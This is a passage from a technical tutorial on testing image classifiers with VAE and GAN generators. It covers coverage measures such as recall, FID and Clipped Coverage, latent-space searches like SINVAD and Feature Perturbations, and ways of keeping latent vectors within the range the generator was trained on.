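$$\text{mean}(\mu_j) = 0, \qquad \text{variance}(\mu_j) + \text{mean}(\sigma_j^2) = 1$$

A mean far from 0 or a variance far from 1 proves a mismatch, but a mismatch is still possible when both are close to those values, because distributions of different shapes can share a mean and a variance. A search that starts from encoded images largely avoids the problem because it does not draw its seeds from the prior. A GAN does not have this form of the problem because its generator trains on random vectors from the same distribution that the tester later samples.

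Both types of model handle rare subgroups badly because training averages the loss over all images. A subgroup that makes up 0.1% of the data contributes about 0.1% of that average. With batches of 64 images, it appears in roughly one batch out of 16. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) reports that the ImageNet classes that are difficult for BigGAN include some with few examples. Dogs are easy for BigGAN because almost a hundred of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds.

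The most troublesome gaps are those that the generator shares with the classifier. Kang and colleagues trained their VAE only on the training set and warned that it might therefore represent other plausible images poorly. If that set has no barred 7s, neither model has learned them, so the tests leave out the inputs that the classifier is most likely to get wrong. Held-out images from the same collection usually have the same gap, so the tester should also check real images from another source, such as a different camera or a later month.

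### Failures that come from the generator

The opposite error is to blame the classifier for a flaw in the generated images. A classifier may fail on the blur in VAE-generated images, or on odd textures that only a GAN produces, and still work well on all the images it receives in use.

To control for this, the tester can compare the classifier's accuracy on real images with its accuracy on their reconstructions. The tester should keep each image paired with its reconstruction, as in this invented example with 1,000 held-out images.

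| | Reconstruction classified correctly | Reconstruction misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Original classified correctly | 885 | 65 |
| Original misclassified | 15 | 35 |

Accuracy falls from 95% on the originals to 90% on the reconstructions. In 65 pairs, the classifier was right on the original but wrong on the reconstruction, so the generator added something misleading or lost something important. In another 15 pairs, the classifier's mistake disappeared on the reconstruction, so the generator must have removed whatever caused it. The accuracy figures alone show only the net loss of 50 correct classifications, not these 15 corrections.

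A classifier's accuracy can fall a long way on reconstructions, as shown by the seeds that VAEs lost on photographs in Maryam and colleagues' benchmark. Even a much smaller drop can make a test misleading. If the classifier gets 0.2% of real images wrong and the generator's flaws cause errors on another 1%, most of the failures will come from the generator.

This control covers only the seeds. A search can start from a clean reconstruction and move to a part of the latent space where artefacts are common. The people who label the failures should therefore also mark any visible artefacts, and the tester should report the affected failures separately.

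### Reconstructing held-out images and known failures

Reconstruction is also the first check of coverage. A VAE's encoder supplies the latent vector, but with a GAN the tester has to find the vector whose image comes closest to the real image $x$, a task called inversion:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \; \ell\big(G(z), x\big)$$

The distance $\ell$ can combine the pixel difference between the two images with the difference between the features that a recognition network extracts from them. To find the latent vector that minimizes $\ell$, the tester can use gradient descent, train an inverter as Zhao, Dua and Singh did, or start gradient descent from the inverter's guess. Gradient descent can also improve on the vector that a VAE's encoder supplies.

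If the reconstruction is bad, either the generator cannot produce the image or the inversion method failed to find the latent vector that produces it. To tell which, the tester can run the same method on images that the generator made, since each of them has a latent vector that reproduces it exactly.

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tried to reconstruct 100 church images generated by a 15-layer GAN. Gradient descent on the latent vector failed, although it works for smaller, five-layer GANs. Starting from a trained network's guess gave slightly better results. The reconstructions became nearly perfect only when Bau and colleagues adjusted the output of an early layer instead of the latent vector.

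Their method can show that the generator cannot produce an image. Every image the generator makes passes through its later layers, so if those layers cannot make an image, neither can the whole generator. But the later layers can also make images that no latent vector leads to, so a close copy from this method does not show that a latent-space search could find the image. A tester can combine the two kinds of inversion. If a latent vector gives a close copy, the image is reachable. If even the layer method fails, the image is almost certainly unreachable. If only the layer method succeeds, the tester cannot tell whether the image is reachable.

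Bau and colleagues made an early attempt to find out what GANs leave out, using models that are now old. Besides inverting photographs, they compared 10,000 generated images with 10,000 real ones, using a network that assigns each pixel to one of 336 object classes. The church generator produced too few people, cars and fences. One early bedroom generator produced too few beds and curtains. StyleGAN produced about the right number of beds and curtains but too few doors, wardrobes and people.

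The generators left out some objects in unexpected ways. When reconstructing a photograph of a church with a large human figure in front of it, one generator drew the church without the person, rather than with a distorted figure. The bedroom generator turned a dining table with a white tablecloth into something like a bed with a white sheet. A tester who only judges whether generated images look realistic would not notice either problem.

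### Checking whether the classifier's answer survives

A reconstruction may look close to the original but lack a detail that affects the classifier's output, so the next step is to run the classifier on both images and compare the outputs. The most useful images for this check are real ones that the classifier is known to get wrong, because they show whether latent-space tests could have found those mistakes.

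Suppose the tester has 50 such failures, and the classifier gives the same wrong label to 30 of the reconstructions. The generator appears able to produce about 60% of failures like these, plus or minus about 14 percentage points. The true figure may be lower because the classifier will mislabel some reconstructions for a new reason. In the table above, it mislabeled 65 of 950 reconstructions whose originals it had labeled correctly.

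The tester should leave the classifier's output out of the distance $\ell$. Otherwise the inversion can find an image that triggers the same wrong label for an unrelated reason, and the original failure will wrongly seem to have survived.

### Measuring precision and recall

Reconstruction deals with one image at a time, whereas precision and recall compare whole collections. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of the real data. Recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of the generator, so it is the one that measures coverage. Sajjadi and colleagues split the distribution of real data $P$ into a part that the generator can produce and a part that it cannot:

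$$P = c\,P_{\text{in}} + (1 - c)\,P_{\text{out}}$$

Here $c$ is the highest recall the generator can achieve, which must be estimated from samples. Sajjadi and colleagues sorted real and generated images into 20 clusters and compared the numbers of each in every cluster. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found this unreliable when many generated images are packed closely together, and used nearest neighbours instead.

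Their method first turns each image into a list of features with a recognition network. It then draws a ball around each generated image, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest generated neighbour. Recall is the share of the $N$ real images that lie inside at least one ball:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\, r_i \in \bigcup_{j} B\big(f_j, d_k(f_j)\big)\Big]$$

where $r_i$ and $f_j$ are the features of a real and a generated image, $d_k(f_j)$ is the radius of the ball, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For precision, the balls go around the real images and the method counts the generated ones inside them. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues use $k = 3$ and 50,000 images of each kind.

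Naeem, Oh and colleagues later proposed a measure called coverage in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020). It draws the balls around the real images and counts how many contain at least one generated image. Another later method, in *CADMA*, uses similar balls but pairs each real image with at most one generated image, and vice versa. Its score is the share of real images that are paired.

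A small invented example shows how these measures can disagree. Each image has a single feature, and $k$ is 1. The five real images have the values 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9, so every real ball has a radius of 1.

| Values of the generated images | Precision | Recall | Coverage | One-to-one score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4, 2.1, 2.5, 3.2, 3.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1.4, 2.1, 2.5, 3.2, 14 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
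| 2, 14, 15, 16, 17 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The generator in the top row produces images close to the real images at 1, 2 and 3 but none close to those at 8 and 9, and all three coverage measures give 0.6. In the middle row, one generated image is badly wrong and lies at 14. Its nearest generated neighbour is 10.8 away, so its ball extends from 3.2 to 24.8 and contains the real images at 8 and 9. Recall rises to 1.0, although the generator still produces nothing like those two images. Coverage avoids this error because its balls depend only on the real images.

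The bottom row has one good image and four bad ones. The good image, at 2, lies inside the balls around three real images, so coverage is still 0.6. The one-to-one score falls to 0.2 because the good image can be matched to only one real image.

### What recent measurements show

*Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) introduces Clipped Coverage, a score that is easier to interpret. It counts the generated images in the ball around each real image, caps each count at the $k$ needed for a full score, and corrects the average so that it decreases linearly as useless images replace good ones. A score of 0.4 means that the generated set covers the real data as well as a set of 40% real images and 60% noise would.

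The best generators they tested scored only about 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and on a set of 70,000 face photographs. The best score was about 0.7 on 1.5 million bedroom photographs and 1.0 on ImageNet. Salvy and colleagues suggest that the scores follow the amount of training data, though the datasets also differ in other ways. Diffusion models did better than GANs on all four datasets.

Coverage can be much lower for medical images. In *M3-Score* (2026), a diffusion model's radiology images had the best fidelity of the four generated sets but covered only 38.4% of the real data. Another model's images covered 0.2%. Real images from a separate group of patients scored 97.0% on the same measure, so that is a more realistic target than 100%. Testers should always calculate this baseline by scoring one set of real images against another.

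None of these measures is fully reliable. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, in *Position* (2025), tested the existing measures of fidelity and diversity on simple cases with known answers, and every measure failed many of the tests. Salvy and colleagues later ran the same tests on Clipped Coverage, which also failed several, though they dispute some of the criteria for passing.

*CADMA* reports an average error of 0.027 for its one-to-one score on four tests, compared with 0.035 for Clipped Coverage and about 0.21 for both recall and the older coverage measure. But these errors depend on what the score is supposed to measure. In one test, the researchers gradually moved images from nine CIFAR-10 classes into the tenth and treated a score that stayed high as wrong. The nine classes become rarer but remain present until the end of that test. This is a loss for a tester who draws random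 samples, because the samples will seldom include those classes, but a tester who searches can still reach them.

The measure should therefore depend on the testing method. Clipped Coverage and the one-to-one score suit random sampling. For a search, the older coverage measure is closer to the share $c$, although it tends to overestimate it because one generated image can cover many real ones. If the older measure is high and the one-to-one score is low, the generator can probably make most kinds of image but makes some of them too rarely. Truncation removes variety, so it should be off during these measurements unless the tests will also use it.

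### Why FID does not settle coverage

Papers on generators often report only the FID. It compares the average features of real and generated images, $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$, and their covariances, $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Very different collections can share these statistics. Suppose there is only one feature, which equals 0 for three quarters of the real images, −2 for an eighth and 2 for an eighth. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. A generator that produces −1 half the time and 1 the other half has the same mean and variance, so its FID is zero, yet it never produces a value that occurs in the real data.

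Real cases are less extreme, but they also show that generators with similar FIDs can differ in image quality and variety. Sajjadi and colleagues show two GANs for MNIST with FIDs of 32 and 29. One draws realistic digits but omits some of the ten, while the other seems to produce all ten but draws them badly. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared versions of StyleGAN trained on faces and found two with almost the same FID. One made good images with limited variety, while nearly every image from the other was visibly broken.

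FID is especially insensitive to rare subgroups. Suppose the generator matches the rest of the data perfectly but leaves out a subgroup that makes up a share $p$ of the data, and the subgroup's average features are a distance $d$ from those of the rest. The first term of the FID is then $p^2 d^2$. For a subgroup of 1%, this term is $0.0001\,d^2$.

### Breaking the results down by class and subgroup

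High overall recall can also hide a missing subgroup. If recall is 0.97 for 98% of the images and zero for the other 2%, overall recall is still 0.95.

Salvy and colleagues added trucks to a set of real CIFAR-10 images while the generated set had none, and Clipped Coverage fell as the number of trucks grew. They report a response when trucks made up 0.00125% of the real set, but that would be less than one image in a set of 20,000, so the figure must be an error. In practice, a small gap would be hard to detect. A missing subgroup lowers the score by roughly its own share, or 0.001 for a subgroup of 0.1%. With 50,000 images, the standard deviation of the score across random samples was up to about 0.008.

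The tester should therefore calculate recall or coverage separately for each class and for each subgroup identifiable from the data, such as images from one camera, site or time of day. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues calculated recall by class for BigGAN and found that it was very low for lemons and broccoli, though both had a good FID. Images of lemons differ little from one another, so a generator can miss much of that variation and still get a low FID. Recall was higher for classes for which BigGAN's images were poor, so attractive images of a class are no evidence of good coverage. If a subgroup has too few images for a stable estimate, reconstructing each image individually is a better check.

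Nobody can label every subgroup in advance, so the tester should also look at the real images that no generated image covers. *CADMA* reports that StyleGAN-XL, a large style-based GAN trained on CIFAR-10, failed to produce old-style aircraft and roosters in a sample of 25,000 images. It also produced too few ostrich-like birds and too many red cars. Scores by class would have shown only that something was wrong with aeroplanes, birds and cars.

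### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose the generator passes these checks reasonably well and the classifier rarely fails on its images. The failure rate on all real inputs is

$$F = c\,a + (1 - c)\,b$$

where $c$ is the share of real inputs that the generator can reach, $a$ is the failure rate on those inputs, and $b$ is the failure rate on the rest. With $c = 0.97$ and $a = 0.2\%$, the reachable part contributes 0.194%. The tests give no information about $b$, which could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the total lies between 0.19% and 3.19%.

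More latent-space tests will not narrow this range, because its width is always $1 - c$. If $c$ is roughly 38.4%, the coverage of the radiology model, and $a$ stays the same, the total could be anywhere from 0.08% to 61.7%. The low end is not reassuring, because a generator trained on the classifier's own data tends to miss the inputs on which the classifier is weakest, which makes $b$ larger than $a$.

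The best way to narrow the range is to measure $b$ on real images. In a held-out set of 10,000 images, the generator cannot reach 3%, or 300 images, and these already have labels. If the classifier gets 15 of them wrong, $b$ is about 5% and the total is about 0.34%. At the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for $b$, about 8.1%, the total is 0.44%.

This calculation is accurate only if the held-out set represents the inputs in use. Suppose all 10,000 images show daytime scenes, but a fifth of the inputs in use are night scenes, which the generator cannot produce. The true value of $c$ is then 0.8 × 0.97, or about 0.78, and the 300 images include none of the night scenes that make up most of the missing part.

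The formula also assumes that $a$ was measured on reachable inputs in the proportions that occur in use. A search instead moves toward failures, and the number it finds depends on the seeds, the step size and the number of rounds. The VAE's success rate of about 36% on MNIST therefore does not mean that the classifier gets 36% of digits wrong. A search that finds no failures does not show that $a$ is zero either, since the failures may be further from the seeds than the search went.

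## Searching the latent space for failures

A search's results depend mainly on the fitness function that guides it and on how far it can move from its seed. With SINVAD, the VAE-based tool by Kang and colleagues, a tester can use the same search for several purposes by changing the fitness function.

### How SINVAD searches

SINVAD picks a random test image $x_0$ and encodes it as a latent vector $E(x_0)$, which has 400 numbers in the MNIST version. It then runs a genetic algorithm:

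1. Make a population of latent vectors by adding Gaussian noise to the seed, $z_i = E(x_0) + \epsilon_i$ with $\epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$.
2. Decode each vector into an image and run the classifier on it.
3. Score each image with the fitness function and keep the vectors with the lowest scores.
4. Recombine the survivors (crossover) and add a little noise (mutation), as in the benchmark, then go back to step 2.

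The basic fitness function looks for any change of class. With $f(x)$ as the classifier's answer, it is

$$\text{fitness}(x) = \begin{cases} \infty & \text{if } f(x) = f(x_0) \\ \|E(x) - E(x_0)\| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An image that leaves the classifier's answer unchanged gets an infinite score, so the search keeps it only if there is no alternative. Among images that change the answer, the search prefers the one closest to the original. SINVAD measures this distance between encoded images, so it must re-encode each decoded image. One benefit is that latent numbers with no visible effect on the image have little effect on the distance.

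The loop described earlier uses the margin between the expected class and its strongest rival to search for a failure, and stops at the first one. SINVAD works in the opposite direction, starting with images that have changed class and searching back toward the seed. Its score gives no guidance until some image has changed class, so the initial noise must be large enough to change the class of at least a few images. A tester can avoid this problem by using the margin until the first class change and the distance from the seed after that.

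The formula also compares the new answer with the classifier's answer for the seed, not with the seed's true label. If the classifier misclassifies the seed, the search may return an image that the classifier labels correctly. Discarding misclassified seeds at the start prevents this.

In *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024) changed the mutation step to reset randomly chosen latent numbers to the seed's values and mutate only the numbers with the most effect. If an image keeps its new class after a number is reset, that number was not needed for the change, and the image is probably now closer to the seed. They report that the new version converges much faster.

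### Searching for a chosen class or a disagreement

To search for a particular wrong answer, the tester replaces the condition for an infinite score with $f(x) \neq t$, where $t$ is the target class. If the search starts from a 4 and the target is 9, only images that the classifier labels as 9 can survive. Many of these searches fail, and the share that succeed indicates how easily the classifier confuses the two classes.

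Another fitness function rewards images on which two classifiers disagree. Software engineers call this differential testing. Its main advantage is that it needs no expected label, because if two classifiers give different answers for a clear digit, at least one must be wrong. But it cannot find mistakes that both classifiers make, and an ambiguous image can cause a disagreement without either being wrong.

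For classifiers $f$ and $f'$, Kang and colleagues give the function

$$\text{fitness}(x) = \begin{cases} \infty & \text{if } f(x) = f'(x_0) \\ m\,\|E(x) - E(x_0)\| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad m = 2 + P_c(x) - P'_c(x)$$

where $c = f'(x_0)$ is the second classifier's answer for the seed, and $P_c$ and $P'_c$ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to class $c$. The factor $m$ is lowest, at 1, when the first classifier has abandoned class $c$ and the second is still certain of it.

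The condition as printed is flawed because it compares the first classifier's answer for the new image with the second classifier's answer for the old one. An image can therefore get a finite score when both classifiers have changed their answers in the same way. Suppose both read the seed as a 4. An image at distance 5 that both read as a 9, with no probability left for 4, scores 2 × 5 = 10. An image at distance 11 that the first reads as a 9, while the second is certain it is a 4, scores 1 × 11 = 11. The search keeps the image at distance 5 because its score is lower, even though the classifiers agree on it. An implementation should also give an infinite score whenever $f(x) = f'(x)$.

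Kang and colleagues tried differential testing on SVHN, comparing their own classifier with VGG-19, a well-known older network. They show a handful of images on which the two disagree. They suggest that if many such images had, say, grey backgrounds, the tester could suspect that one of the networks performs poorly on them, but they call the results far from conclusive.

### Does latent search give more realistic images?

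The earlier comparison of pixel search with latent search used hill climbing, a simpler algorithm that changes one number at a time and keeps the change if the score improves. The score was the gap between the image's surprise adequacy and a target value. Surprise adequacy measures how unusual the classifier's internal activations for an image are compared with those for the training images.

The evidence that the latent search gave the more realistic result is a few example images that Kang and colleagues judged by eye. The starting points also favoured the latent search, since a random latent vector usually decodes to something like a digit, while random pixels are already static. The 2024 paper also shows pixel searches that start from real digits. These end in recognisable digits covered in noise, so pixel search does not always destroy the image, but the latent results still look cleaner.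 (The pseudocode that Kang and colleagues give for hill climbing keeps a change when the score rises. For this score, where lower is better, the comparison has to be reversed.)

In their 2020 paper, Kang and colleagues checked whether the genetic algorithm finds images near the classifier's decision boundary. They kept dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons, active after training and measured how much the class probabilities varied as different neurons dropped out. The measure averaged 0.7456 for 10,000 MNIST images made by SINVAD, compared with 0.1365 for the ordinary test images. Another pair of results, 0.7853 and 0.0202, is labelled CIFAR-10, although the description of the experiments mentions only MNIST and SVHN.

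The paper calls the measure a variance, but its formula adds the standard deviations of all the class probabilities. If only two classes are involved, a total of 0.7456 means that each probability has a standard deviation of about 0.37, so the prediction is very unstable. The 2024 paper used a simpler measure, the difference between the two highest class probabilities. On MNIST, this difference averaged 0.06 for SINVAD's images and 0.996 for the test images. On ImageNet-32, which is ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, the averages were 0.04 and 0.20.

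These results confirm that the search finds the nearest image to which the classifier gives a different answer, which is what its score rewards, but they do not show that the classifier is wrong about those images.

### How people saw SINVAD's images

The 2024 paper added a large human study. For each of 100 seeds, Kang and colleagues took the real image and three altered versions near the same decision boundary. One version came from SINVAD. The other two came from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which both alter pixels using the classifier's gradients. They did this for MNIST digits and EMNIST handwritten letters, with about 300 participants for each.

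Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much each image resembled the seed's class and how much it resembled the class on the other side of the boundary. The confusion score was 5 minus the difference between the ratings. An image rated 5 for resemblance to a 7 and 1 for resemblance to a 9 scores 1, and an image rated 3 for both scores 5.

SINVAD's image was the most confusing of the four for 55% of the digit seeds and 58% of the letter seeds, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The effect was modest. For digits, a random SINVAD image would be more confusing than a random FGSM image about 63% of the time, counting ties as half. People also spent slightly longer on SINVAD's images.

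| Average | Real images | Carlini and Wagner | FGSM | SINVAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two ratings, digits | 6.24 | 6.24 | 6.15 | 6.12 |
| Sum of the two ratings, letters | 6.44 | 6.49 | 6.38 | 6.55 |
| Seconds per image, digits | 6.13 | 6.69 | 6.90 | 7.20 |
| Seconds per image, letters | 6.64 | 6.93 | 7.19 | 7.35 |

Kang and colleagues use the sum of the ratings to show that the images are still meaningful, since static would get a low rating for both classes. But the sum is a weak test of realism, because a perfect 7 gets 5 + 1 = 6, and so does a poor shape that slightly resembles both a 7 and a 9. Nobody asked the participants whether the images looked like real handwriting.

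The study supports the claim that moving through a VAE's latent space changes how an image looks to people, while pixel attacks mostly affect the classifier. This both helps and hinders a tester who wants usable failures. If people cannot tell whether an image is a 7 or a 9, the classifier's answer is hardly a mistake, a problem discussed in the later section on labels.

### Using the success rate to detect bad training data

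SINVAD's most useful result does not require anyone to label the images. The class escape rate is the share of targeted searches that succeed:

$$\text{escape rate}(s \to t) = \frac{\text{searches from class } s \text{ that reach class } t}{\text{all searches from class } s \text{ toward class } t}$$

Kang and colleagues made 1,000 attempts for each pair of digits. They then mixed up a proportion $\alpha$ of the labels for two classes, trained new classifiers on the altered data, and checked whether the escape rate or the ordinary test error rose first. The 2020 paper did this for 0 and 1. The 2024 paper used three pairs of digits that the classifier rarely confuses, and three unlikely pairs from ImageNet-32, such as spiders and Siamese cats.

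With up to 10% mixing, the escape rate correlated with $\alpha$ much more strongly than test error did (0.877 versus 0.525 on MNIST, and 0.829 versus 0.454 on ImageNet-32). At 20% and above, the two measures tracked $\alpha$ about equally well.

A likely reason is that most test images lie far from the decision boundary. Bad labels can move the boundary a long way before it crosses any of these images. The search starts from the same images but looks for the boundary itself. It also gives finer measurements. MNIST has only about 1,000 test images of each digit, and a good classifier may mistake none of the 0s for a 1. If 5% of 1,000 searches succeed, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, so a rise to 8% would be hard to explain by chance.

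This is harder to use in practice, because Kang and colleagues subtracted the escape rate of a classifier trained on clean labels, and a tester who suspects bad labels has no such classifier. The tester can instead compare the current classifier with an earlier version, or look for high rates in pairs where they would be surprising, such as 0 and 1. A pair like 4 and 9 will have a high rate anyway because the digits look alike. The VAE, the step size and the number of rounds must stay the same, since they affect how often a search succeeds.

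The size of the latent space also matters. In the 2024 paper, VAEs with fewer than about ten latent dimensions reconstructed unusual digits badly, and three of them turned the same 7 into a 3, a 9 and a 4. Above ten dimensions, the classifier's accuracy on reconstructed images soon levelled off, then fell once the latent vector was larger than the image. Kang and colleagues suggest that once accuracy has levelled off, a smaller latent space may be better because it is quicker to search.

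### Changing the generator's internal activations

A search can also change the outputs of the generator's early layers instead of the latent vector, as Feature Perturbations does. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) did this in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* with a pretrained BigGAN that makes 512-by-512-pixel ImageNet pictures. They changed the outputs of only the first six of its 18 layers, because later layers tend to control details such as edges and colours.

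If $g_i$ is the generator's $i$-th layer and $h_{i-1}$ is the output of the layer before it, the method computes

$$h_i = g_i(h_{i-1}) + p_i$$

where $p_i$ is a list of small adjustments. Each adjustment passes through the remaining layers, so the result is usually a coherent change to the picture. A dog can move across a lawn, for instance, and the lawn will fill in behind it.

The search starts with a random latent vector and a class label, and with every adjustment at zero. It then follows the gradient to lower the loss

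$$L(p) = \max_{y \neq t} P_y(x_p) - P_t(x_p) + c$$

where $x_p$ is the adjusted image, $t$ is the wrong class that the tester wants and $c$ is a margin. When $L$ falls below zero, the classifier prefers the wrong class by more than $c$. Unlike SINVAD, this search needs access to the classifier's internals to compute gradients.

The method limits the total size of the adjustments, $\|p\| < \epsilon$, to keep the expected label. Dunn and colleagues found that they did not need to enforce the limit, because the adjustments grew slowly and the search ended while they were still small. In their earlier experiments with people, about 80% of the tests kept their label. They write that increasing $\epsilon$ would raise this share, but they must mean decreasing it, because a higher limit allows larger changes.

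### Can the tests reveal a known fault?

Dunn and colleagues deliberately trained eight classifiers to rely on an irrelevant feature. For example, they trained one to tell palaces from castles by the weather, using several hundred pictures labelled "palace" if the sky was clear and "castle" if it was cloudy, whatever the building. They then made 200 tests for each classifier, half in each direction, and counted how often the irrelevant feature had visibly changed as expected.

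| Classes | Irrelevant feature | First class to second | Second class to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf, husky | Snow or grass | 68% | 36% |
| Palace, castle | Clear or cloudy sky | 67% | 73% |
| Screen, monitor | Switched on or off | 48% | 32% |
| Screwdriver, ballpoint pen | Direction of slope | 21% | 9% |
| Coffee mug, cup | Handle on right or left | 15% | 16% |
| Alp, volcano | Strong or weak colours | 94% | 88% |
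| German shepherd, golden retriever | Tongue in or out | 25% | 34% |
| Orange, lemon | Leaves or no leaves | 69% | 11% |

This is stronger evidence than a count of misclassifications, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each classifier. The high percentages are convincing because a tester who saw the sky cloud over in most of the palace images whose label changed to "castle" would soon suspect that the classifier was relying on the sky.

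The low percentages are harder to interpret because some features will change by chance during any search. Dunn and colleagues compare the percentages with zero, the figure they give for pixel methods, which cannot change the weather or move a handle. A better comparison would be the same count for a classifier without the fault. The researchers also judged the images themselves, knowing which change to look for, whereas a tester would have to notice the pattern unprompted.

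The lemon result shows that gaps in the generator can hide a fault. To get a lemon classified as an orange, the search should add leaves, but BigGAN rarely makes lemons with leaves. A tester who searched only for lemons misclassified as oranges might miss the fault.

Dunn and colleagues then tested EfficientNet-B4, a leading ImageNet classifier at the time, and found at least 200 failures for each pair of classes. These failures had no simple pattern such as cloudy skies. Each test took 0.8 minutes on average, so a set of 200 takes about two hours and 40 minutes.

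They also asked whether pixel attacks find the same faults. If so, a classifier trained to resist pixel attacks should do equally well on both kinds of test. Two such classifiers correctly labelled 56% and 53% of the pixel tests made for EfficientNet-B4, but 27% and 24% of the tests made with the generator.

Lost labels could account for some of this gap. If 20% of the generator's tests no longer show the expected class, and all of those were counted as errors, the classifiers' accuracy on the rest is at most 34% and 30%, still far below their accuracy on pixel tests. The gap was smaller for tests made against another classifier, an ordinary ResNet50, with accuracies of 36% and 32% on pixel tests and 25% and 22% on the generator's tests. The same correction raises the accuracies on the generator's tests to about 31% and 28%, so those results provide little evidence about whether the faults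 differ.

Some of the images look unrealistic. Dunn and colleagues argue that realism is unnecessary if the class is recognisable, because a classifier that changes its answer from palace to castle when clouds appear is using the wrong feature. This is a good argument for using such images to diagnose a fault, but we can't tell from it how often the fault will matter in use.

### Keeping the search within the generator's training range

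A search that leaves the region where the generator was trained may find the generator's flaws instead of the classifier's. Checking each latent number separately is not enough to prevent this, because a high-dimensional Gaussian vector can be atypical even when each of its numbers is typical.

Most GANs train on latent vectors drawn from a standard Gaussian. The squared length of such a vector is the sum of the squares of its numbers. Each square has an average of 1 and a variance of 2, so for $d$ numbers

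$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z\|^2 = d, \qquad \mathrm{Var}\,\|z\|^2 = 2d$$

With 100 numbers, the squared length is about 100, give or take 14, so the length is about 10, give or take 0.7. Nearly all the vectors used in training have a length between 8 and 12. The probability density is highest at the centre, but the centre takes up so little of the space that training vectors almost never land near it.

Mutation steadily lengthens vectors. Random noise in 100 dimensions is almost perpendicular to the vector it is added to, so their squared lengths add. With $\delta = 0.1$, each mutation adds about 1 to the squared length. After 100 mutations, the squared length has risen from 100 to about 200, and the length from 10 to about 14, almost six standard deviations above the average. Crossover does much less harm, because joining 40 numbers from one ordinary vector to 60 from another gives a vector of ordinary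 length.

#### Clamping

Clamping resets any number outside a fixed range, often −3 to 3, to the nearest end of the range. This prevents extreme values but hardly limits the vector's length. Clamping leaves a 100-number vector with every number at 3 unchanged, although its length is $3\sqrt{100} = 30$, three times the normal length. It also alters about 24% of ordinary 100-number vectors, because they have at least one number outside the range.

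A tighter range does not solve this. Keeping every corner of the box within length 10 would require a range of −1 to 1, but almost a third of the numbers in an ordinary vector fall outside that range.

#### Limits on length and distance

A more direct method is to rescale the vector after each mutation:

$$z \leftarrow \sqrt{d}\,\frac{z}{\|z\|}$$

The density of a standard Gaussian depends only on length, so a rescaled vector is as typical of the training vectors as any other of the same length. But the vector can still move to the far side of the latent space, where the image has little in common with the seed.

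Limiting the distance from the seed, $\|z - z_0\| \le r$, deals with both problems if $r$ is small. If the seed has length 10 and $r = 2$, the length of $z$ stays between 8 and 12. The image is also more likely to keep its label, but the search can't find failures further away. Two independent 100-number vectors are typically about 14 apart, so a limit near 14 would barely keep the search close to its seed.

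#### Spherical interpolation

Some methods mix two latent vectors $a$ and $b$. Linear interpolation, $(1-t)a + tb$, takes the straight line between them, which passes too close to the centre. For two independent vectors of length 10, the midpoint has a length of only

$$\sqrt{\frac{100 + 100}{4}} \approx 7.1$$

which is about four standard deviations too short. Spherical interpolation follows an arc instead:

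$$z(t) = \frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,a + \frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,b$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the vectors, usually close to 90 degrees. At the midpoint each vector then has a weight of about 0.71 instead of 0.5, and the length stays at 10.

| Method | Possible lengths (normal is about 10) | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping to −3 and 3 | 0 to 30 | Allows very unusual vectors |
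| Rescaling | 10 | May lose all connection with the seed |
| Distance limit of 2 | 8 to 12 | Misses failures further away |
| Linear interpolation | About 7 to 10 | Midpoints are too short |
| Spherical interpolation | About 10 | Only reaches images between two chosen ones |

For a GAN with a Gaussian latent space, a sensible default is to set a small distance limit and rescale after each mutation. If the search finds too few failures, the tester can raise the limit gradually.

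A VAE's encoder maps each image to a Gaussian distribution. The mean vector leaves out that distribution's spread, so it is usually shorter than a random draw from the prior. If the distributions have an average variance of 0.5 per dimension, the mean vector in a 400-dimensional latent space has a length of about 14, while a random draw has a length of about 20. SINVAD's first step adds noise of length 20 to the mean vector, which gives a length of about 24. Some of its first candidates may therefore lie outside the training range, although this does little harm if many of the 400 dimensions barely affect the image. Because of prior mismatch, a vector of typical length can also land where there are no training images. The tester should measure the vector lengths and the range of each dimension on encoded training images instead of relying on the formula for a Gaussian. In a VAE, clamping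 each dimension to its own measured range is more useful than clamping them all to −3 and 3.

The tester can decode a few dozen vectors at lengths of 7, 10, 12 and 14 to see how quickly the images get worse, which this arithmetic doesn't show.

The search can also score inputs for realism. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) combines an existing test objective with a VAE's estimate of how probable the input is, and uses gradient ascent to raise both. Byun and colleagues use a plausibility penalty, which the next section explains.

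### Speech recognition

The same kind of search works on other data if a suitable generator exists. Wilbrand Peña and colleagues used a text-to-speech model to test Whisper tiny, a small speech recogniser. Their tool, GATAS, starts from a written sentence, so the expected transcription is known.

The text-to-speech model represents each phoneme (a single speech sound) by 512 numbers. A sentence with 30 phonemes has 15,360 numbers, too many to search efficiently. GATAS instead draws one set of random numbers with the same average and spread as the originals, and searches for how much of it to mix into each phoneme:

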